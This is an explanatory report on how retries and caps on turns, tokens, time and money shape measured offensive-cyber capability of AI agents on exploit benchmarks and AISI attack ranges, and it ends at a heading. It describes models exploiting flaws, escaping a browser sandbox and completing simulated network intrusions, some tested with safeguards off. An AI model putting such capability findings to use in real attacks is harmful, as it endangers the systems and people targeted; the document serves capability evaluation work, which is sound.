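The table compares these results with the earlier ones and with the scores the agents would have reached if every task had been equally hard for them.

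| Test and agent | One attempt | Several attempts | If all tasks were equally hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58% | 81% (10 attempts) | over 99.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| New York tasks, Qwen3-14B, untrained | 2.0% | 3.0% (2 attempts) | 4.0% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| New York tasks, Qwen3-14B, trained | 7.7% | 9.6% (2 attempts) | 14.8% | Zhuo and colleagues |
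| Linux kernel, GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 84% (5 attempts) | 93% | Jang and colleagues |
| Windows kernel, GPT-5.4 | 24.0% | 35% (5 attempts) | 75% | Jang and colleagues |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% (4 attempts) | 96% | noze |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% (4 attempts) | over 99.9% | noze |

Given three more attempts on SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra solved 93% of the tasks it had missed the first time, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 29% of those it had missed. Astra, the stronger model, had failed mostly by chance, while Sol could rarely or never solve many tasks.

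Extra attempts can also change how agents rank. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved repairing security flaws. The four leading agents were within three points of each other at pass@1. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 138 tasks and in some but not all attempts on another 44, which gave it a pass@4 of 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all four attempts on fewer tasks, 132, but in some on another 66, so its pass@4 was higher, at 79.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra at pass@1 but slightly ahead of it at pass@4. These tasks were defensive, but pass@1 and pass@4 are calculated the same way for attacks.

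For long attacks, a few extra attempts can determine whether testers see any success. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI cyber range that simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is 20%, a test with only three attempts would show no successes about half the time.

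Extra successes may only find the same weaknesses again. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave agents two independent attempts at finding flaws in each configuration. In 42 of the 44 cases where both attempts succeeded and could be compared, they found the same weakness. Similarly, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at exploiting Firefox, almost every success relied on the same two bugs. This repetition matters mainly to defenders who want to find every flaw.

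An attacker can also spread extra attempts across different models. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, but only 91 were the same, so together they exploited 186. Adding the other models and some longer runs brought the total to 239. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use different strategies. Chance probably explains part of the difference, since each model had only one attempt per flaw under the standard limit. A second attempt by Mythos Preview might also have exploited some of the flaws it had missed.

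## How do caps on turns, tokens, time and money end a run?

Retries help only if each attempt can last long enough to reach a solution. Agents use turns, tokens, minutes and dollars at very different rates, so which agents run out first can depend on the unit of the cap. UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, has separate limits for messages, turns, tokens, clock time, working time and cost.

### What each cap penalises

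Turn caps penalise agents that take many small steps. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared security agents on Cybench. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per run and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145, but their average costs per run were similar, at about $0.36 and $0.42. A spending cap would therefore affect the two models similarly, but a cap of 50 calls would cut off far more of DeepSeek's runs.

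The meaning of a turn can vary. Lee and Brumley define a turn as one round of thinking plus one tool call, but they prompt agents to send independent commands together in one response. If such a response counts as one turn, agents that batch their commands get more done under the same cap.

Token caps penalise agents that keep long histories, because the model reads the history again at every turn. They also penalise models that write a lot before they act. In ExploitBench, output per turn varied about threefold between models.

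Time caps penalise slow models and slow tools. In ExploitBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 took an average of 169 seconds and 32 turns to reach the code that the patch had changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly four hours and 144 turns. The turn counts differed by a factor of 4.5, which is much less than the difference in time but more than the roughly twofold spread that Lee and Brumley report.

Some of this time doesn't depend on the model. Only two GPT-5.5 runs in the baseline version of ExploitBench got past V8's sandbox, the barrier that confines a malicious script to one part of memory. The published mean and standard deviation imply that one run took about 47 minutes and the other more than 14 hours, although they used about 150 and 210 turns. The slow run probably spent most of its time waiting for the provider.

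Inspect can exclude some of these delays by limiting working time, which UK AISI defines as clock time minus waiting, for example before the software retries a request that exceeded the provider's rate limit. An example in the UK AISI documentation limits an agent to 10 minutes of working time on a CTF, with a 30-minute limit on clock time as a backstop. But some providers don't report how long a request took, and working time then still includes retries.

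Slow tools can also use up a time limit. Each agent in ExploitGym had four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, so compiling a large program could take a large part of its two hours, whichever model it used. ExploitBench has no time cap on the whole run, but it ends any command after 60 seconds.

Money caps penalise expensive models. The table gives averages from the baseline version of ExploitBench for five models that gained some control over memory inside the sandbox. The turns and times cover only the runs that gained this control, and the cost is for a whole run.

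| Model | Turns to first control of memory | Clock time to the same point | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 139 | 76 minutes | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 155 | 119 minutes | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 161 | 64 minutes | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 60 minutes | $35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 192 | 60 minutes | $6 |

The most expensive model cost more than 30 times as much as the cheapest, while the slowest took twice as long as the fastest. The $2 cap on CyberGym's leaderboard would cover about 1% of the cost of an average Mythos Preview run.

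The scaffold also affects cost. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, instead of the standard scaffold, the average cost fell from $51 to $10, and the model gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, up from 13. A $20 cap would have stopped many runs in the standard scaffold but few in Codex. A price cut could also raise a model's score under a money cap without any change to the model.

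### Why the token count grows so quickly

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold normally sends the history again at every turn. Suppose, for illustration, that each turn adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and output. The model then handles about $2{,}000t$ tokens at turn $t$, and the total after $N$ turns is

$$2{,}000\,(1+2+\dots+N)=1{,}000\,N(N+1)$$

After 50 turns, the history is only 100,000 tokens long, but the run has used about 2.5 million tokens. Another 50 turns would bring the total to about 10 million, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the tokens used.

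Small steps therefore also use up a token cap faster. An agent that produced the same 100,000 tokens in 25 turns of 4,000 would use 1.3 million tokens in total, about half as many.

At some point the history no longer fits in the context window. One solution is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens and triggered compaction when the history passed 130,000 tokens. Suppose that the summary is 10,000 tokens long and that each turn again adds 2,000. The history then takes 60 turns to fill up again and averages about 70,000 tokens over that cycle:

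$$60\times 70{,}000=4.2\text{ million tokens}$$

A budget of 50 million tokens would last about 12 cycles, or roughly 700 turns. Without compaction, 700 turns would use about 490 million tokens, and the history would grow to 1.4 million tokens, longer than many models' context windows. With compaction, total token use rises in proportion to the number of turns.

The 2,000 and the 10,000 are assumptions, but the resulting average of 70,000 tokens per turn is realistic for long runs. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their logs that 250 turns on a software engineering benchmark correspond to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. The average is lower when histories are shorter. The 200 CyberGym runs analysed in *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 23,600 tokens per turn, with 776.6 million tokens over 32,924 turns.

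These conversions matter when testers combine caps. Under the same assumptions, an agent uses about 6 million tokens in 100 turns. If testers allowed 50 million tokens but capped runs at 100 turns, success would stop rising at around 6 million tokens. Readers might conclude that the model gains nothing from a larger token budget, when the turn cap had kept it from using most of its budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps and timeouts can produce such false plateaus.

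Prompt caching lowers the price of the repeated history but not the token count. The provider stores the text it has already processed and charges less for it when the next request starts with the same text. Lee and Brumley found that about 99% of their prompts could use the cache when sent directly to the provider, compared with none when sent through an intermediary. Sending requests directly halved the cost and left the scores unchanged. Under a money cap, an agent with caching could have done about twice as much work as one without, while a token cap that counts all input would have stopped both at the same point.

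Testers can also slow the growth of the history by limiting what goes into it. ExploitBench returns at most 2,000 characters of any command's output. This saves tokens at every later turn, but the agent may need extra turns to read a long file.

### ExploitBench and its 300 turns

In ExploitBench, the agent receives the vulnerable source code of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build an attack. Software checks for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers:

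1. reaching the patched code
2. triggering the flaw
3. gaining control of memory inside the sandbox
4. gaining control of memory outside it
5. redirecting the program and running the attacker's own code

Lee and Brumley gave each model its three 300-turn runs per flaw in both a baseline and a "nudged" version.

In the baseline version, the agent gets no guidance after the opening prompt, which instructs it not to give up but does not mention the turn cap. In the nudged version, the scaffold also sends messages during the run. If the agent goes 50 turns without requesting a grade, the scaffold prompts it to submit what it has. At turn 225, which is 75% of the budget, the scaffold reports how many turns remain and prompts the agent to focus on the highest capability it can still reach. If the agent stops early, the scaffold prompts it to continue.

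Some models did better with the nudges and others did worse. GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. The nudges may not have been the main cause of Gemini's drop, because it also had about three times as many provider errors in the nudged runs, some of which ended runs early.

With nudges, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. The message at turn 225 might explain this pattern, since it favours securing partial results over starting something new, but so might chance. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 flaws across the two versions combined, which means it did so on 13 flaws in both versions and on eight in only one. The difference of two between the totals is small compared with those eight.

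Lee and Brumley did not test a higher turn cap. They argue that more turns would do little for the publicly available models, partly because each capability takes about ten times as many turns as the one before. The increase was less steep for Mythos Preview, which took an average of 139 turns to first control memory inside the sandbox and 206 to first control it outside.

The 300-turn cap probably held Mythos Preview back. The runs that escaped the sandbox took 206 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so a moderately slower run would have hit the cap before escaping and been left out of that average. The successful escapes also took just over two hours on average, so many would have failed under a two-hour limit.

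### ExploitGym and its two hours

ExploitGym has a broader set of targets, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. It proves success by reading a secret it could not otherwise reach. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences such as memory address randomisation.

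Software often contains more than one flaw, so an AI judge also checks whether the agent exploited the one it was given. Mythos Preview did so for 157 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 for 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if every captured secret counts, however the agent obtained it. Cheng and colleagues say that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file, which might explain a little of the gap.

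Wang and colleagues also ran these two models with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 achieved almost all of its roughly 15 successes in the first 30 minutes. It kept working past that point, averaging 67 minutes per run even under the two-hour limit. Mythos Preview was still exploiting new flaws well after two hours, and its total had not clearly levelled off by the end. The two-hour limit therefore cut off much more of the stronger model's capability and understated the gap between the two.

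Under the two-hour limit, all the models together exploited 190 different flaws, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Opus 4.6 hardly improved, so nearly all of the 49 additional flaws must have come from Mythos Preview. But if the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, luck would account for some of the 49.

How much a time cap cuts off also depends on the task. Anthropic gave models 18 patched flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and timed how long they took to trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 within 40 minutes and had triggered a fourteenth by about three hours in total. Working exploits took longer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote its first in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. A one-hour cap would have kept 13 of the 14 triggered flaws but perhaps only one of the eight exploits.

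### Applying a lower cap to a finished run

Testers don't need a new set of runs for every budget they want to study. They can run an agent once with a high cap, record when each success occurred, and count only the successes that came before a lower cap. This is a retrospective cap. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the score at a budget of $t$ tokens as

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

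Here $s_i$ is the final score of run $i$, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose one run succeeds after 2 million tokens, another after 9 million, and a third never does. The score is 0 at a budget of 1 million tokens, one third at 5 million and two thirds at 10 million. AISI's capability curves use the same principle.

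Retrospective caps cost little and remove one source of noise. If testers run an agent separately at $1 and at $2, the $1 runs can score higher by luck. If both scores come from the same logs, the $2 score cannot be lower than the $1 score.

But a retrospective cap can only show the effect of a smaller budget. Kassianik and colleagues replayed their logs with a cap of $0.80 per task to see how much the spending above that amount had contributed. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score on Cybench did not change, but its original cap had been $0.75, so the logs contained almost no spending above $0.80 to remove. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show what the model could do with more money.

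The method also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap. This is reasonable for Kassianik and colleagues' runs, because they did not tell agents their cost or token budgets. But an agent that knows its budget might try the most obvious attack straight away if it has 50 turns, and read the source code first if it has 500. Cutting the 500-turn log at turn 50 would then understate what the agent could do in 50 turns, because it would still have been reading at that point.

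ExploitBench's nudged version has this problem. In a 300-turn run, the agent gets a message about its remaining turns at turn 225. A log cut at turn 150 leaves out that message, but in a real 150-turn run the agent would have received it at about turn 112. Baseline runs are safer to cut because neither the prompt nor the scaffold includes the number of turns left.

The scoring rule can also inflate scores. In some of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the agent could submit many answers without feedback on whether any was correct. The formula gives credit from the first correct answer, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the last answer lowered the scores on most of their benchmarks. On a CTF where a checker confirms the flag, the agent gets feedback and can stop once it succeeds.

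### Where 776 million tokens went

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues studied how agents use their budgets. They ran four agents on the same ten CyberGym tasks, once with no token-saving method and once with each of four such methods, for a total of 200 runs. The agents knew where input enters the program but had no description of the flaw. Any crash of the vulnerable program counted as a success, and each run had a two-hour limit.

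Finding and understanding code used 43.1% of the tokens, and working out how to trigger a flaw used 17.3%. The division between the two depends on judgement. When Lu and colleagues reviewed the labels, they moved 3,065 turns from the first category to the second, which more than tripled the second category's share but hardly changed the combined share of about 60%. That 60% includes the history the model reread at each turn, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the tokens were new code or new reasoning.

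The agents failed in 67 of the 200 runs, mostly because they struggled with the same two activities. Working out the trigger accounted for about 40% of the obstacles that Lu and colleagues identified, and finding or understanding the code accounted for another 28%. In 38 of the failed runs, the agent used up its budget or stopped without ever seeing the result of testing an input on the real program.

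Agents that spent more did not solve more tasks. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without any token-saving method, OpenCode solved all ten tasks for a total of $8.58. EnIGMA solved five for $21.06, and the Cybench agent solved five for $49.34. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent drop the older part of their history, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this may have made the agents repeat lost analysis. The agents also had different tools, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from how they handled their history.

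These figures also don't show that a higher cap is useless. An agent that finds a crash early can stop, while one that finds nothing may continue until its time runs out. Failure therefore causes an agent to use more of its budget, and hard tasks cause both failure and higher use. A fair test of a higher cap would give the same agent more budget on the same tasks, as Wang and colleagues did with their six-hour runs.

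The token-saving methods were no more dependable. They shortened the history, ranked possible flaws, reported which code an input had reached, or provided a map of the program. Lu and colleagues compared each of the 160 assisted runs with the same agent's unassisted run on the same task. Both runs succeeded and the assisted one cost less in only 39 of these pairs. The most common problem, in 59 pairs, was unsuitable information from the method, such as a ranking that pointed to the wrong flaw. Some methods also relied on a second model, whose cost could cancel out the savings. With the map of the program, EnIGMA's total cost rose from $21 to $58 and its successes fell from five to two. Each configuration had only one run per task, so some of this change could be chance.

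Lu and colleagues then built a tool that records how input travels through the program and what would make a given operation unsafe, so the agent can look this up later. On 20 other tasks, the tool cut total cost by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode, with no fewer successes. The agents had apparently been spending part of their budgets working out the same things repeatedly.

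## How far does success keep rising with a larger budget?

A retrospective cap gives an agent's score at one smaller budget. Repeating McFadyen and colleagues' calculation for every budget up to the real cap gives a capability curve, which plots the success rate against the budget per attempt.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task, each capped at 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 800,000 tokens, one after 3 million and one after 40 million, while the other two are still working when they reach the cap. The curve of success rate against token budget rises to 20% at 800,000 tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 40 million. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so each doubling of the budget takes up the same width.

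The 60% is a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more tokens. The two attempts counted as failures were stopped at 50 million tokens, and a higher cap could turn them into successes without affecting the three that had already succeeded. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore treats any score as a minimum if the curve is still rising at the cap. The measured figure also depends on luck, since another five attempts with the same cap might include only two successes.

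### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

In March 2026, AISI published a joint study with Irregular, a company that assesses the hacking abilities of AI models. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method.

Success rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. They benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in a set of 71, the number of AISI tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. With a 10-million-token cap, these tasks would have seemed beyond every model tested. Runs with the larger budget cost only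 about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If $S(T)$ is the success rate at a budget of $T$ tokens and $d$ is the gain per doubling, then

$$S(T)\approx S(T_0)+d\,\log_2\frac{T}{T_0}$$

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.64 doublings of the budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, doubling from 2 million tokens requires 2 million more per attempt, while the same gain from doubling at 50 million requires 50 million more. The model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%.

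The rule can hold only over a limited range. In the example, the line reaches 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion, and a real curve would flatten before either point.

Differences between tasks could explain the logarithmic shape, just as they explain the power law for repeated attempts. Suppose equal numbers of tasks need 1 million tokens, 2 million, 4 million and so on. Each doubling of the budget then brings the same number of new tasks within reach. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions.

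The curve's shape therefore depends on the test as well as the model. AISI's longest CTF would take an expert 12 hours, so the test can't show whether a model that solves it reliably could also solve longer tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens. A flat curve over those tasks would not indicate the model's limits.

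The March study covered only hacking tasks, and AISI notes that results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, suggest that large budgets may not help on all software engineering tasks. AISI also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, although older models with the same type of scaffold gained less. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to establish the exact rates. The curves and plateaus could therefore shift with more runs, and the rise from 5% to 30% is an illustration rather than a measurement.

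### Ten models on 71 CTFs

McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTFs. The oldest was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest was the later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Each model made five attempts per task with a cap of 50 million tokens, and a checker showed the agent whether it had succeeded.

To decide whether a curve was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

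$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here $y$ is the success rate in percentage points. Dividing by $\log_{10}2$, or about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain per tenfold increase. Growth counted as weak if the slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase. All ten models had slopes above that threshold at 50 million tokens.

But the threshold is low. A slope of 1, compared with about 18 for AISI's hypothetical model, corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts, so one late success adds 0.28 points, and two are enough to pass the threshold. No curve was completely flat, but some could have been close to it.

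Newer models gained more from larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's success rate rose with budget, from the point where it passed 5% to the point where it flattened, or to the budget cap if it never did. Ranking the models by steepness gave almost the same order as ranking them by release date (Kendall's τ = 0.944, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed orders). The correlation between release date and success at 50 million tokens was also 0.944.

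These two correlations are almost the same finding. None of the ten curves flattened before the cap, so a model's steepness depends only on the budget at which it passed 5% and its final score. Newer models passed 5% at somewhat lower budgets, but that trend was much weaker (τ = −0.36). Most of the difference in steepness therefore comes from the models' final scores.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

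A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks that older ones could not, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated each effect separately, adjusting for task difficulty. For the CTFs, the table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

| Component | What it measures | Change from oldest to newest |
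|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of tasks the model solves in at least two of its five attempts | Up 49 percentage points |
| Reliability | Success rate on the tasks within the model's reach | Up 22 percentage points |
| Efficiency | Output tokens needed to solve a task within reach | Down by about 75% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress across six benchmarks, which also covered mathematics, medicine and software engineering, came mainly from reach and reliability. On the CTFs, efficiency also improved a great deal. Newer models can reach harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so the researchers also looked at the 27 tasks within reach of all ten models. On those tasks, output tokens fell by about 60%. Total tokens may have changed by a different amount, because output is only part of the token budget.

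The estimates also suggest that newer models saved the most tokens on harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues interpret the coefficient the opposite way in their guide to the coefficients, but their equation measures difficulty by how often models solve a task. Higher values therefore mean easier tasks, and the positive coefficient means smaller savings on them. This pattern is less certain than the overall saving because few of the older models could solve the harder tasks.

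Reach and reliability are hard to separate with only five attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five, compared with 91% for a model with a 60% chance. The task would probably count as within reach for only the second model, even though both can solve it. Reach also depends on the token cap, since a model limited to 10 million tokens can't complete a task that takes 40 million.

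Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A newer model with a higher curve therefore can't necessarily solve every task the older one could.

### The Last Ones

CTFs mostly test one skill at a time. The Last Ones, the 32-step AISI range that GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts, requires an agent to combine many skills in one long attack. The agent starts without credentials in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move between machines until it can take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The curve for a range like this normally shows the average number of steps completed, so it can rise even if no attempt completes all of them.

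*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) compared seven models on this range. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the agent. The best single run completed 22 steps.

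Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, an increase of about 60%. The tenfold larger budget added roughly six steps, compared with the eight gained from 18 months of new models. If each further tenfold increase also added six steps, Opus 4.6 would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit. AISI later reported that no model it had tested completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens would therefore have given every tested model a completion rate of zero, although the number of steps completed would still have shown progress.

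Results on AISI's ranges improved quickly over the rest of the year. Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy is a harder company network with stronger security controls and no planted route in.

| Model | Range | Attempts completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | AISI |
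| GPT-5.5, later result | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | None | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | AISI |

Each model made only ten attempts, so the completion rates are imprecise. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be due to chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

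By December, two newer models had solved Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the two newer models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In a Russian news report, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, Antipov (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, compared with AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token range run with Opus 4.6.

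A larger budget could hardly raise GPT-6.2 Astra's completion rate on Zero Energy. A useful next test would be to lower the cap until the model starts to fail.

It's less clear whether the newer version of Mythos Preview had reached its limit on The Last Ones. AISI expected recent models to improve beyond 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues classed this version's curve as flat at a high, though not maximal, number of steps. They analysed five attempts per model. One more step in one attempt would have added 0.6 points and put the slope above their threshold, so the flat result implies that no attempt gained a step between 50 million and 100 million tokens. Attempts that had already finished couldn't gain any, so if the completion rate was around 60%, only about two attempts could still have improved. That is too few to show that more tokens wouldn't help.

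### Where a larger budget added little

Older models often levelled off early. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's curve on The Last Ones flattened at a low number of steps, while the newest models' curves climbed steeply beyond 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found a plateau for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they attribute to a lack of capability. This seems to conflict with the March paper, which reported no plateau, but the same caution about five attempts applies. AISI also averaged 15 runs of Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so the change in the set of runs could have altered the curve's shape.

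Some more recent models have also stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. A forecast based on its progress up to that point would have overestimated how far it would get with more tokens.

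Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found a similar barrier on 30 web CTFs. They ran GPT-5 in three scaffolds. The first used a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could reject the agent's actions, and the third also had a planner. They compared these with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, running Opus 4.5. All four systems solved 19 of the 30 tasks. The GPT-5 systems had three attempts at each task and Claude Code had one.

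The scaffolds raised the success rate but not the number of different tasks solved. Out of 90 attempts, the single agent succeeded 45 times and the version with a planner succeeded 53 times, but neither solved more than 19 different tasks. Successful attempts took about 11 turns on average, while failed attempts by the single agent often reached the 50-turn cap. In one of these, the agent found a way around a website's input filter by turn 31, but it never used it to attack the site and spent many of its remaining turns searching image files for the flag.

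Bouchari and colleagues attribute the common ceiling to fundamental limits in how language models reason about security, but they did not test large budgets, so their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. At the 2,000 tokens per turn assumed earlier, 50 turns would use about 2.5 million tokens, one twentieth of AISI's cap. The agents also lacked the browser they needed for the three tasks that involved running malicious scripts on a web page. The planner identified the weakness in all three, but the agents could not exploit it.

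### Why some curves flatten

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. An agent attacking a server can try an exploit, read the error and revise the exploit. Without such feedback, an agent may use more tokens defending a wrong answer.

McFadyen and colleagues' other benchmarks allow a rough comparison. Their published gains come from budget increases ranging from less than twofold to more than 600-fold, so the table gives the average gain per tenfold increase.

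| Benchmark | Tools for checking work | Budget increase | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Yes | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Yes | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | No | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Yes | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
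| HealthBench (medical advice) | No | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The pattern partly supports AISI's explanation. Scores barely changed on HealthBench, where the agent has no tools, and two of the three largest gains came on benchmarks with tools. The TerminalBench figure is uncertain because it covers a small increase. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it did not, so feedback seems to have helped there.

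SWE-Bench Pro fits less well, since agents could run the code they were repairing but gained little from more tokens. This may be because a repair can pass the agent's own checks and still fail the hidden tests. Of the attempts without feedback, 92% ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. A CTF avoids this problem because the agent can tell a real flag from a failed attack. But AISI ran its hacking tasks only with feedback, so its results can't show how much of the gain depended on feedback.

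Poor context management can also flatten a curve. Bouchari and colleagues found that agents lost track of attacks that extract a secret piece by piece, because the growing input filled the context window. Summarizing earlier context (compaction) might help, but the summary can leave out a detail that the agent needs later. AISI says that earlier models struggled to keep track of their progress, recover from failures and plan over long runs. Newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold can't be the whole explanation. Running one model with and without compaction at the same budget would show how much compaction contributes.

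Other plateaus seem to reflect a lack of skill. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary IT steps in Cooling Tower, and the newer version completed the range a month later. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. These comparisons show that a better model can get past an obstacle, but the weaker one might also have done so with a much larger budget. A stalled curve also doesn't show which skill is missing. AISI notes that GLM-5.2 may have lacked either the hacking knowledge for a particular step or the ability to plan and keep working over a long attack.

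Real software is much harder for these models than prepared puzzles. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in the company's Atomic suite at least once, but only 19 of 197 in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on FrontierCyber, and that its successful runs would have cost substantially less at the same token prices. It still failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and, like GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none in the hardest category. As in ExploitGym, some of the unsolved challenges may be impossible.

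## How does the budget change time horizons and the measured pace of progress?

Testers often summarise a model's results on tasks of different lengths as a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. They can compare the horizons of successive models to estimate how quickly AI is improving. Both the horizon and the estimated pace depend on the budget per attempt.

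### From human times to a horizon

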